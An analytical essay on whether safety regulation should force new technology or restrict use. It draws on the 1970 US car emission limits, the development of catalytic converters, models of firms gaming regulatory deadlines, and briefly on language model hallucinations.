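# Should safety regulation assume a problem can be solved, or that it is permanent?

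## Two assumptions and the rules that follow from them

Much safety regulation concerns failures that engineers already know how to prevent, and there the regulator's main job is to make every firm take the precautions that careful firms already take. The difficult cases are useful technologies that sometimes fail dangerously in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. The regulator then has to guess whether the problem can be solved. A regulator who assumes that engineers will find a fix if the law gives them a reason to look would set a standard that no existing product can meet and a deadline for meeting it. If the regulator assumes instead that the problem is permanent, the sensible rule is to limit who may use the technology, where and when.

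A hypothetical portable gas heater has a valve that should close when the flame goes out. Once in 1,000 uses, the valve sticks and gas escapes. People light these heaters a million times a day, including 300,000 times in closed rooms, where the gas can collect and explode. That makes 300 dangerous leaks a day.

A regulator who believes that engineers can build a better valve might ban, starting in five years, the sale of any heater whose valve sticks more than once in 100,000 uses. The rule doesn't specify the valve's design. If firms develop one that meets the limit and owners replace their old heaters, dangerous leaks will fall from 300 a day to three and everybody will keep a warm room, but until then the leaks will continue at 300 a day.

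A regulator who believes that valves will always stick at about this rate might instead forbid people to light the heater in a closed room. That rule works immediately, to the extent that people obey it, but it does not improve the valve, and it leaves 300,000 rooms cold each day.

A cautious middle course is to require every firm to match the most reliable product already on sale. Suppose one manufacturer sells a heater whose valve sticks only once in 4,000 uses. If the regulator makes every other firm match it, dangerous leaks fall to 75 a day fairly soon, and there is little risk of demanding something impossible. But the rule gives no firm a new reason to look for a better valve.

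The expected harm from the heater is the number of uses, times the chance of failure per use, times the harm per failure. A standard for the valve lowers the chance of failure. The rule about closed rooms doesn't change that chance, but it removes the uses in which a failure does the most harm.

### The rules and the risk they leave

A *technology-forcing standard* is a binding performance requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the regulator makes the rule. "Performance" means that the rule fixes a result, such as leaks per 100,000 uses or grams of pollutant per mile, and lets firms choose the device. Lane, writing on energy-efficiency rules for products, found no universal definition, and sources differ on how far beyond existing technology the standard must reach. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a survey of climate research by the UN's climate panel, gives the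 modest example of a refrigerator efficiency requirement slightly beyond the level of the time. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), by a committee of the National Research Council, refers to technology that works in an experiment or a pilot project but is not yet ready for wide commercial use. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 went further. According to the historian Ann Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), no technology that could meet the Act's standards existed when Congress passed it. A standard of that kind depends on someone inventing the technology, and not just on firms manufacturing something that already works in a laboratory.

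A *best-available-technology standard* requires polluters to do as well as the best methods already in use. Such standards are central to air pollution control around the world, as Morag Levine (2024) notes, and they tie the limit to what is technically and economically feasible. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require factories that emit toxic air pollutants to perform at least as well as the top 12 percent of similar sources, as the EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* explains. The Clean Water Act requires the agency to identify the "best available technology economically achievable" and, as the Center for Progressive Reform points out, to consider cost. In *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, the law professor Thomas McGarity (1994) credited this approach with tremendous cuts in ordinary water pollution.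 But firms made those cuts largely by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe, and McGarity concluded that such standards bring the worst performers up to existing practice but rarely produce new technology.

A *use restriction* is a rule that limits who may use a technology, or where, when or for what purpose they may use it, up to a full ban. In the 1970s, the EPA placed a typical partial restriction on the pesticide chlordane. It withdrew permission for other uses but still allowed chlordane against termites, because its staff doubted that industry could quickly produce an acceptable substitute. McGarity thinks the exception was probably a mistake, since thousands of people were exposed to chlordane through the one remaining use.

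In practice, a ban can also force the development of new technology. Mirex was a pesticide that the US government sprayed from bombers over the southern states to kill fire ants. When the EPA and the other parties to a legal dispute agreed to phase it out over two years, the only registered substitute was chlordane, which was also on its way off the market. Four companies applied to register new substitutes well within the two years. McGarity argues that nobody would have developed a rival product while the government was giving mirex away for free. In a case like this, regulators are betting on a replacement for the product, whereas with a technology-forcing standard for the heater they are betting on a repair. Where a replacement is likely, there is rather little difference between restricting a technology and forcing a better one.

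*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after people have taken the required safety measures. The entry *residual risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of international technical standards, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. For the heater, a better valve is a designer's measure and an open window is a user's. Residual risk can be large even under a strict rule. In 1986 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit for asbestos in workplace air to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre, because that was the lowest level most workplaces could feasibly reach. McGarity recounts that OSHA concluded workers breathing air at the new limit still faced a "significant risk" of cancer.

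### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who argue that a failure is permanent often call it *irreducible*, meaning that nobody can remove it. The word covers at least three claims, and a different rule follows from each.

It may mean *never zero*, in the sense that some failures will remain whatever engineers do. This is true of the heater and of almost every physical device, including many that people readily use, so it doesn't determine whether a product is acceptable. Standards bodies call an acceptable risk tolerable, and Electropedia's entry *tolerable risk* (2013) defines it as risk that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A regulator can misuse "never zero" in two ways. One is to conclude that failures can't be reduced, and drop a standard of one in 100,000 because perfection is out of reach. The other is to demand a heater that never leaks.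 No firm can comply with that, so the rule either amounts to a ban or goes unenforced.

It may mean *not with known methods*, which is a claim about engineering at a particular time. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers advised that this requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", as quoted by the National Research Council. Their advice made a temporary lack of technology a bar to regulation. The reasoning was close to circular, because manufacturers had little reason to perfect a device that no one had to buy. Congress took the opposite view in the 1970 law, which ordered cuts of 90 percent in the main car pollutants. Its chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries would have to do "what seems to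 be impossible at the present time". In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the approach for factories and power stations in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*. As Johnson describes the ruling, states could set limits that were not yet feasible where they needed them to reach national air quality standards.

Or it may mean *not at an acceptable cost*. A method exists, but somebody has judged it too expensive. That judgement depends on who pays, how a life or an injury is valued, and prices that change. It is also hard for an outsider to check, because regulators often rely on industry for cost figures and firms may have an interest in withholding them, as Lane observes. The engineering can be disputed too. Resources' *Environmental rule making in action* describes great differences of opinion over whether a new technology has proved commercially feasible.

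A regulator can do harm by confusing a problem that nobody knows how to fix with one that is expensive to fix. If the better valve exists but costs $40, a regulator who accepts that the leak is "impossible to fix" permanently exempts a failure that a fall in price might remove. If no better valve exists, heavy fines for leaking heaters cannot produce one by the deadline, and they act as a tax on heating until somebody invents it. A fix that industry calls impossible may also just need more time. When the EPA ordered American service stations to offer unleaded petrol, the oil industry argued that it could not clean the lead out of its tanks and fuel lines by the 1975 deadline. The courts upheld the rule in all important respects, the EPA granted a delay, and by McGarity's account the stations were selling unleaded petrol by the late 1970s.

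### Four outcomes

The regulator assumes that the problem is solvable or that it is permanent, and may be right or wrong either way.

If the regulator assumes the valve can be fixed and is right, the heater becomes about 100 times safer and people lose nothing they valued. The downsides are the research expense, a more expensive heater, and the leaks that happen while everybody waits for the fix.

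If the regulator assumes that the valve can be fixed and it cannot, the wait for a fix brings no benefit. At 300 dangerous leaks a day, a five-year wait allows more than half a million, nearly all of which a rule about closed rooms could have prevented. When the deadline arrives, the regulator can enforce the standard, which takes the heater away from everyone, including people who only used it outdoors. Or it can grant a *suspension*, a formal postponement of a deadline because firms cannot meet the standard in time, and the leaks continue. Fear of this outcome has held back courts and legislatures. In 1970 New York's highest court declined to shut down a cement plant that was covering its neighbours in dust. One neighbour, Oscar Boomer, was confident that the company would find a way to clean up if it faced closure in 18 months, but in McGarity's reading the judges did not share that confidence.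 Congress likewise refused to ban the internal combustion engine in the early 1970s because it was unwilling to risk the turmoil if carmakers failed to produce another engine. McGarity advises reserving the boldest forcing for cases in which doing nothing is itself severely harmful.

If the regulator correctly assumes that the failure is permanent, people stop using the heater in closed rooms, as they should. This is a real loss, but no better rule was available, and firms have not spent years on a valve that nobody could build.

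In the remaining case, a regulator treats a solvable failure as permanent. People then go without heat in closed rooms for years unnecessarily, and those who break the rule still use the old valve. This mistake is harder to notice than a missed deadline because there is no date on which anyone has to admit it. It may also last longer because firms have less reason to invent a solution if they expect the restriction to stay regardless. Assuming that a failure is permanent protects people only if a restriction follows. The outcome was worse in Los Angeles in the 1950s because the county's lawyers treated the lack of a device as decisive and the county did not limit driving instead.

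Waiting to find out which assumption is true is also risky. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that nobody can foresee a technology's effects well until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. Johnson thinks Collingridge overstated how hard it is to change, and points to the car, which changed far more under regulation after 1970 than the people involved thought possible. If Johnson is right, a late start on forcing is less hopeless than it looks, though it doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime.

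### Why the question has returned

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to go together, and that answers questions by producing probable text. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, as Amanda Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin regards hallucinations as mostly a technical issue and credits better models and tools for much of the recent fall in new cases, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the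 third. Others think the problem is permanent, but the dispute mixes different senses of "irreducible". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) holds that a model's accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer (an *abstention*). *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucinations are unavoidable, because no finite past can guarantee correct answers in an unlimited future. Courts in China, Germany and the United States have already had to decide who is responsible when a hallucination does harm. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Shimeng Cai finds that their cases share several issues, including whether a company must eliminate hallucinations or only take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

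## How a technology-forcing standard works: the 1970 car emission limits

The car limits in the US Clean Air Act of 1970 are the usual example of technology forcing. Congress set them before anyone had a car that could meet them, and new cars met two of the three limits five or six years late. The limits covered three exhaust pollutants. Hydrocarbons are mostly unburned fuel. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns with too little oxygen. Nitrogen oxides form when engine heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, and they react with hydrocarbons in sunlight to produce smog.

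### What Congress demanded

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-604* (1970) required new cars from model year 1975, which began in the autumn of 1974, to emit at most a tenth of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide allowed for 1970 models. From model year 1976, new cars could emit at most a tenth of the average nitrogen oxides that the EPA measured from 1971 cars not subject to a limit on those gases. In June 1971 the EPA set the first two limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The limit for nitrogen oxides came to 0.4 grams per mile.

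Manufacturers could use any device or engine they liked, but the car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. A company needed a certificate from the EPA to sell a new model, and selling without one carried a fine of up to $10,000 per car, well above the price of an ordinary car at the time. A fine of that size is close to a ban, because no manufacturer could pay it on every car and stay in business.

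For other vehicle pollutants, the same law told the EPA to allow industry enough time to develop the technology and to consider the cost. Congress fixed these limits and dates itself, and left the agency only one way to relax them. The head of the EPA could suspend a limit for one year, on four conditions:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The industry had made "all good faith efforts" to comply.
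- The company had established that effective technology was not available in time.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that it was.

Even then, the agency had to set an interim limit as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

The Act also made it harder for carmakers to withhold what they knew. The Academy, an independent scientific body, was to report every six months on whether the limits were feasible. The EPA had to test any control system submitted to it and publish the results, so a parts supplier could show that a device worked even if no carmaker wanted to buy it.

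### Who had to prove that it was impossible

Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972. Within a month Ford, Chrysler, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester, a maker of light trucks, had done the same. They told the EPA that nobody had technology ready for mass production. Dexter (1979) recounts in *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way* that several makers of catalytic converters disagreed. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system whose metal coating speeds up reactions that turn pollutants into harmless gases. Engelhard, a metals and chemicals company, had road-tested one for 25,000 miles, and emissions had stayed within the 1975 limits. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975.

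The EPA collected data on 500 test cars, partly by subpoenaing companies that had not applied. Only one car had met the limits in a test, and none had run the full 50,000 miles, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that settled the dispute. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, still refused every application in May 1972. He believed that the companies had to prove the technology was unavailable, and that they had failed to do so because his staff could predict that their cars would pass.

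The prediction rested on a short formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means the car gets dirtier with age. For Ford, the EPA used factors of about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner. The Academy used 2.5. The choice was decisive, because a car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 grams with the EPA's factor, well under the limit of 0.41, and at 0.75 grams with the Academy's. The EPA had assumed that owners would replace the converter once, but the judges complained that it never explained why there would be no deterioration at all.

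The evidence on GM was even weaker. GM had done little testing of the type of converter the EPA considered best, so the agency took the emissions of GM cars with no converter and calculated how much an Engelhard converter, tested mostly on Fords, would remove. The forecast for the three big manufacturers therefore rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

In a February 1973 ruling, the court rejected the companies' broadest argument, that "available" technology had to exist already when they applied. Engineers could keep improving a device during the two years before production, and the EPA could take likely improvements into account. The judges also agreed that the companies had to present evidence, since they had the test data. But the companies had done that, and the tests showed failure, so the EPA had to show that its more hopeful prediction was reliable.

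How much proof to demand depended on which mistake would do more harm. George Allen, an EPA official at the hearings, thought that wrongly refusing to suspend the limit would be easier to correct than wrongly suspending it. If the industry failed to meet the limit, the agency could still relax it, but if the agency suspended a limit that the industry could have met, it probably could not undo the decision.

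The judges came to the opposite conclusion. They thought a one-year suspension would do little harm to the air, because 1974 models already emitted 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls, by the Academy's estimate. They also thought that insisting on the 1975 limits might even increase pollution, because the new equipment made engines stall and burn more fuel, and buyers who disliked it might keep their older, dirtier cars longer.

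A wrong refusal looked worse to the judges. The EPA could in theory shut down the car industry if the 1975 models failed, but the judges did not believe it would, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. They expected the EPA to relax the limit at the last minute, which would hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet it. Ford was ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories to meet the full limit and the EPA then relaxed it to suit GM, Ford would be stuck with cars that cost more and drove worse than GM's.

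This judgement was about a delay that covered only a single year's cars, which would still be under some limit, at a time when the technology was improving quickly. Allen's argument would be much stronger for a failure that kills people every day and has no partial remedy.

The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider rather than granting the suspension itself, and it suggested interim limits. It also treated the 1976 deadline as absolute, and argued that a narrow safety valve makes it easier to be strict about everything else. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but said he did not know enough to judge the EPA's statistics. He would have required the agency to let opponents challenge its methods before it decided, so that experts could debate the technical questions in front of the public and other scientists.

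### The interim limits and the two-way catalyst

The evidence improved a great deal in eleven months. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, the historian Vinsel studies the EPA's suspension hearings as a way for regulators to produce technical knowledge, and the second round, in March 1973, did that. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's conclusions from that round. Six of GM's test cars had now completed 50,000 miles, and three of them finished within the 1975 limits while two came close. Ruckelshaus thought that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass.

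By then Ruckelshaus was more worried about manufacturing than about invention. The industry would need over ten million converters in the first year, and neither the carmakers nor their suppliers had significant experience mass-producing them. The carmakers predicted "recurrent and widespread production stoppages". Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted this warning if it had come only from companies with an obvious interest in delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts and stood to lose business from a postponement, said the same in the strongest terms.

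In April 1973 he granted the one-year suspension and used the interim limits to phase in the converter. In California, which had about a tenth of national car sales, the limits were strict enough to require a converter on every conventional new car. Elsewhere, he expected most models to meet the limits without one. In July the EPA also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
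|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits that Congress ordered in 1970 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Final limits under the 1977 amendments | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The converters in the 1975 cars were two-way, or oxidising, catalysts. Hot exhaust flows over a surface coated with platinum and similar metals, where leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen to form water vapour and carbon dioxide. The metal speeds up the reaction without being consumed. Ruckelshaus estimated that even a mediocre catalyst would destroy 80 percent of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons passing through it.

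Oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to raise its octane rating, and the residue in the exhaust stopped catalytic converters from working properly. Converters were therefore practical only if drivers could buy unleaded petrol. The EPA required new cars with converters to use it, under rules that *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates to 1974.

Carmakers then installed more converters than Ruckelshaus had thought the interim limits would require. No 1974 model had one, but about 81 percent of new cars in 1975 had an oxidising catalyst, by the National Research Council's figures. GM put converters on all its cars, including small ones that could have passed without them. Dexter gives two commercial reasons. GM wanted to recover its investment in converters, which one observer estimated at about $215 million. Converters also let engineers tune engines for fuel economy again,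 because they cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine. This mattered to GM, whose 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American producer's. Chrysler wanted to meet the limits by changing its engines instead, but had to put converters on three-quarters of its 1975 cars.

### More delays and the three-way catalyst

The EPA and Congress repeatedly postponed the full limits. The hydrocarbon limit was due in 1975, and the EPA's suspension moved it to 1976. Congress moved it to 1977 in the *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974*. In early 1975 the EPA, by then under Russell Train, postponed it to 1978 because of fears that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which did not happen. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 moved it to 1980. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, date the full carbon monoxide limit to 1981, while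 Dexter dates it to 1982.

Carmakers continued to warn of shutdowns during these years. The Congressional Record for 1975 describes their claim that the next limits would force them to stop producing some models and add to unemployment. In June of that year, the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) announced that President Gerald Ford wanted Congress to extend the existing limits for five years. Congress gave the industry part of what it wanted in the 1977 amendments, which raised the permitted level of nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. That part of the original standard was therefore weakened as well as delayed. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* nevertheless found that Congress had kept the same basic approach.

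Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because a catalyst has to take oxygen away from them, whereas it removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by adding oxygen. A two-way catalyst only adds oxygen, so it doesn't remove nitrogen oxides. Carmakers had been reducing them by lowering the combustion temperature, mainly by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, but these methods tended to make cars less efficient or less pleasant to drive.

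A three-way catalyst, which uses rhodium as well as platinum, can remove all three pollutants at once. It works only if the engine receives air and petrol in almost exactly the proportion for complete combustion, about 14.7 to 1 by weight. With more air, it removes much less of the nitrogen oxides, and with more petrol, much less of the other two pollutants. No carburettor of the 1960s could hold the mixture that steady, so the system includes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that uses the sensor's signal to adjust the fuel supply continuously.

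In early 1975, GM's vice-president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California's air regulator announced that Volvos fitted with one had emitted an average of 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile in tests, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. All three figures were below the limits Congress had chosen in 1970, which the American industry was fighting as impossible. The cars also used less petrol than the more polluting Volvos on sale in other states.

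Ford's engineers and others in the industry had some fair objections. Owners had to replace the oxygen sensor every 15,000 miles, rhodium was scarce, the system relied on expensive fuel injection, and nobody had made it work on the six- and eight-cylinder engines that most Americans had. Manufacturers dealt with these problems quickly. By 1978 Ford and GM were selling some three-way systems in California with an electronic carburettor in place of fuel injection, and larger engines had three-way systems by the 1979 and 1980 model years. The National Research Council found that 69 percent of new cars in 1981 had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both.

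The limits have fallen much further since then. Lee and colleagues report that the standards the EPA completed in 1999 and phased in from 2004 required a new car to emit 98 percent less hydrocarbons and 95 percent less carbon monoxide than an uncontrolled 1965 car. Johnson's timeline shows a fall from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in 2004, figures that match the limits for nitrogen oxides. These limits apply to individual new cars, so total pollution has fallen by less wherever people drive more miles or keep old cars running.

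### How much of the invention came from the law?

The catalytic converter predated the 1970 Act. In 1957, researchers working for the carmakers' trade association reported that an oxidising catalyst was the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. They warned readers not to expect one on a car soon, partly because of the lead in petrol. They thought it more practical to develop a catalyst that could tolerate lead than to remove the lead from petrol.

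California then ran something close to a trial of technology forcing, though not quite intentionally. A 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls one year after it certified that practical devices existed at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from outside suppliers such as Universal Oil Products and W. R. Grace. In August the carmakers announced that they could be ready for the 1966 models. They used their own engine adjustments and air pumps, and the suppliers' catalysts stayed off the market, although only Chrysler's system was cheaper than these.

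So the carmakers changed their estimate of what was possible within five months, once somebody else had a product to sell. But the catalysts of 1964 only had to meet California's much looser rules. In 1970 nobody had a converter that would meet the Act's limits for 50,000 miles and that factories could produce by the million. The Act led to the years of engineering that turned the two-way catalyst from a promising device into a reliable one, and then to its adoption in nearly every new car. Converters also needed unleaded petrol, and federal regulation got it into service stations, which no converter company could have done alone.

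The three-way system is a better example of forced invention, although the American carmakers did not do most of the inventing. Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973. The version in the Volvo combined a catalyst from Engelhard with a sensor and fuel injection from the German company Bosch. Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab adopted the system because rising wages and a strong currency were hurting their American sales, and they hoped better technology would protect them. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system was practical to mass-produce, and the government might have weakened the limits.

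California also deserves some of the credit. Since the early 1960s, federal limits had generally followed the state's by at least one model year, and the Volvo system went on sale there because California's 1977 limits were stricter than those elsewhere. Manufacturers could therefore learn to produce a new device for a tenth of the market first. The arrangement also gave Congress evidence from outside the industry that a limit was achievable. The Volvo results, for example, provided such evidence while members were debating whether to postpone the nitrogen oxide limit again.

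The Act produced less innovation in engines than its supporters wanted. Congress expected carmakers to look for new kinds of engine, according to the D.C. Circuit, but most concentrated on adding converters to the old one. Honda was an exception, and in December 1972 the EPA certified that Honda's new engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Chrysler later developed a "lean-burn" engine that used extra air to burn fuel more completely. Tighter limits on nitrogen oxides put both designs at a disadvantage, because efficient, hot combustion produces more of those gases. The law let companies choose their technology, but the combination of limits favoured converters.

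Patent records offer a broader test than the history of one device. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) collected car emission control patents by company from 1970 to 1998. They used patent applications as a measure of innovation, tested whether companies applied for more when the limits became stricter, and interviewed people involved in the work. They concluded that the standards induced innovation and that American companies became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. In the published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), they found that both carmakers and component suppliers introduced more advanced technology under the standards.

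This is good evidence that the rules increased research, though it does not measure how many of the inventions would have appeared anyway. Unless researchers adjust for importance, a patent count gives a minor valve improvement the same weight as the three-way catalyst. Causation can also run both ways, because regulators tighten limits when they see better technology coming. The finding about American companies also fits poorly with the history of the three-way system, because the decisive demonstration came from Sweden and Germany.

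The best reason to think that the converter would not have spread without regulation is that no carmaker bought the certified catalysts available in 1964. Drivers also had little reason to pay for one, since nearly all the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to other people. The National Research Council notes that European governments required new emission controls only after the controls had succeeded in the American market. Europe therefore offers no example of the technology maturing without regulation.

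At about the same time, the same carmakers faced a technology-forcing rule on crash protection, which went much less smoothly. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the two and argue that how an agency implements such a rule strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads. One difference was that the EPA could grant only a one-year delay, after which the carmakers had to ask Congress for more time, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines.

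## Why firms may not deliver: deadlines, credibility and gaming

A deadline gives a company a reason to do research only if the company expects missing it to be expensive. Technology-forcing standards are weak on this point because the firms that have to solve the problem know the most about whether it can be solved, and they save money if the regulator postpones the deadline. When a firm reports that it has failed, outsiders can't easily tell whether the problem was too hard or the firm didn't try.

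Before the 1970 Act, the Justice Department investigated whether the four largest American carmakers had conspired to delay pollution controls, as the environmental law blog Legal Planet recounts in *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation in Emissions Control*. The department sued in 1969, objecting among other things to an agreement to share pollution-control patents without royalties, which meant no company could get ahead of the others by inventing something. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the charge.

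### When research is worth the money

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes the firm's choice clearer. A firm can spend R on research, which raises its chance of finding a solution by d. If it finds one, it spends C on building it into its products. If it doesn't, it misses the deadline, and the regulator fines it F with probability e. A solution therefore saves the firm eF − C, which is the fine it could expect minus the cost of complying. Research is worth the money if

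R < d(eF − C)

Suppose the research costs $100 million and raises the chance of success by 0.5, compliance costs $200 million, and the fine is $1 billion. The firm will invest only if it thinks the probability of a fine is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the expected fine is $400 million, so a solution would save the firm $200 million after compliance costs. Raising the chance of that saving by 0.5 is worth $100 million, which equals the cost of the research.

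If the firm puts the probability of a fine at 0.3, it would install a solution that somebody else had found, because installing it would cost $200 million and the expected fine is $300 million. But the firm wouldn't fund a search for a solution, and the regulator might mistake it for a firm whose problem can't be solved.

Firms need a stronger threat to take on harder problems. If the same research raised the chance of success by only 0.1, the firm wouldn't pay for it even if the fine were certain, since the expected saving would be $80 million. The regulator could raise the fine, but few companies will believe it would impose one that would bankrupt a major employer, so e may fall as F rises.

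The probability of a fine also depends on how many firms fail. Suppose the regulator would fine a firm with probability 0.9 if it alone missed the deadline, but with probability 0.1 if every firm did. A firm that expects its rivals to succeed should invest, because the research saves it an expected $350 million. A firm that expects everyone to fail should do nothing and accept an expected fine of $100 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Each firm only has to expect the others to hold back, so they don't need to conspire. In the 1973 suspension dispute, the judges likewise doubted that the EPA would shut down an entire industry.

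### What the published models add

A regulator may have good reason to back down from enforcing a rule, even if it sincerely meant to enforce it. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, considers rules that require heavy investment before they take effect. If a firm hasn't invested by then, enforcing the rule can be very costly to society, and firms can work out in advance that the regulator may back down.

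*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) added a regulator who doesn't fully know what the industry is capable of inventing. In the illustration above, this regulator wouldn't know d. In Yao's model, as summarised in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), firms choose their research spending jointly and the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance. Combined with the regulator's incomplete knowledge, this gives the industry an incentive to spend too little on research.

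Gersbach and Glazer's *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1998) compares policy tools for cases where firms can "hold up" a regulator, forcing it to drop a rule by refusing to make an irreversible investment. An emissions tax may not prevent this, presumably because a government that won't enforce a ruinous standard won't charge a ruinous tax either. Tradeable permits can prevent it, and Gersbach and Glazer show that every firm may invest even if nobody ends up trading. The likely reason is that a firm that invested alone could sell its spare permits to the others, so firms can no longer safely refuse to invest and count on the others to do the same.

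Puller adds competition between firms. In this model the regulator announces a standard, the firms do research that makes compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Successful research tends to make the regulator tighten the standard, which raises the inventor's own costs and discourages research. But the tighter standard also raises the costs of rivals that did less research, and the inventor can take customers from them. A monopolist has no rivals to hurt, so it does less research if the regulator is free to change the standard. With a few competing firms, a regulator who is free to change the standard can get more clean technology than one who has to stick to it.

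Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Firms have less incentive to do this if rivals can copy the invention, as they could under the carmakers' patent agreement, or if the regulator is afraid of driving firms out of business. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that setting a refrigerator standard at the most efficient firm's level would reduce competition.

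Puller's model assumes that the problem can be solved. In it, research spending always produces a predictable result, and a firm can meet any standard if it pays enough. The model therefore helps explain why firms might not solve a problem they could solve, but it can't help a regulator recognise when a problem is beyond their ability.

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered large carmakers to produce zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery electric cars. These had to make up 2 percent of the vehicles the companies produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. McConnell and Leard (2021), in *Pushing New Technology into the Market*, class the rule as technology forcing because carmakers had not yet produced such vehicles.

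The board reviewed the programme every two years, as Collantes notes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, and relaxed it repeatedly. In 1996 it dropped the quotas for 1998 and 2001 but kept the 10 percent quota for 2003, according to its fact sheet *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004). In 1998 it allowed very clean cars that still had some emissions to count for up to six of those ten percentage points. In 2000 it upheld the mandate but ordered another review, and its announcement, *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*, cited the shortage of electric cars, their cost and doubts about demand.

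In 2001 the board halved the remaining pure electric quota to 2 percent of sales. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) described the cut as an apparent admission that batteries were still too expensive and performed too poorly. Carmakers sued anyway, a federal judge blocked enforcement for the 2003 and 2004 models, and the board moved the start to 2005. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that the largest carmakers later asked for more time to make batteries and fuel cells cheaper.

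It is hard to say how much of this was a hold-up. Puller attributes the retreats to a lack of commercially feasible vehicles, but mentions that supporters of electric cars accused manufacturers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation. Both explanations may be partly right, because a company that expects a retreat will spend less on developing batteries, which keeps them expensive. Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, study innovation and political influence as strategies that the same company can combine.

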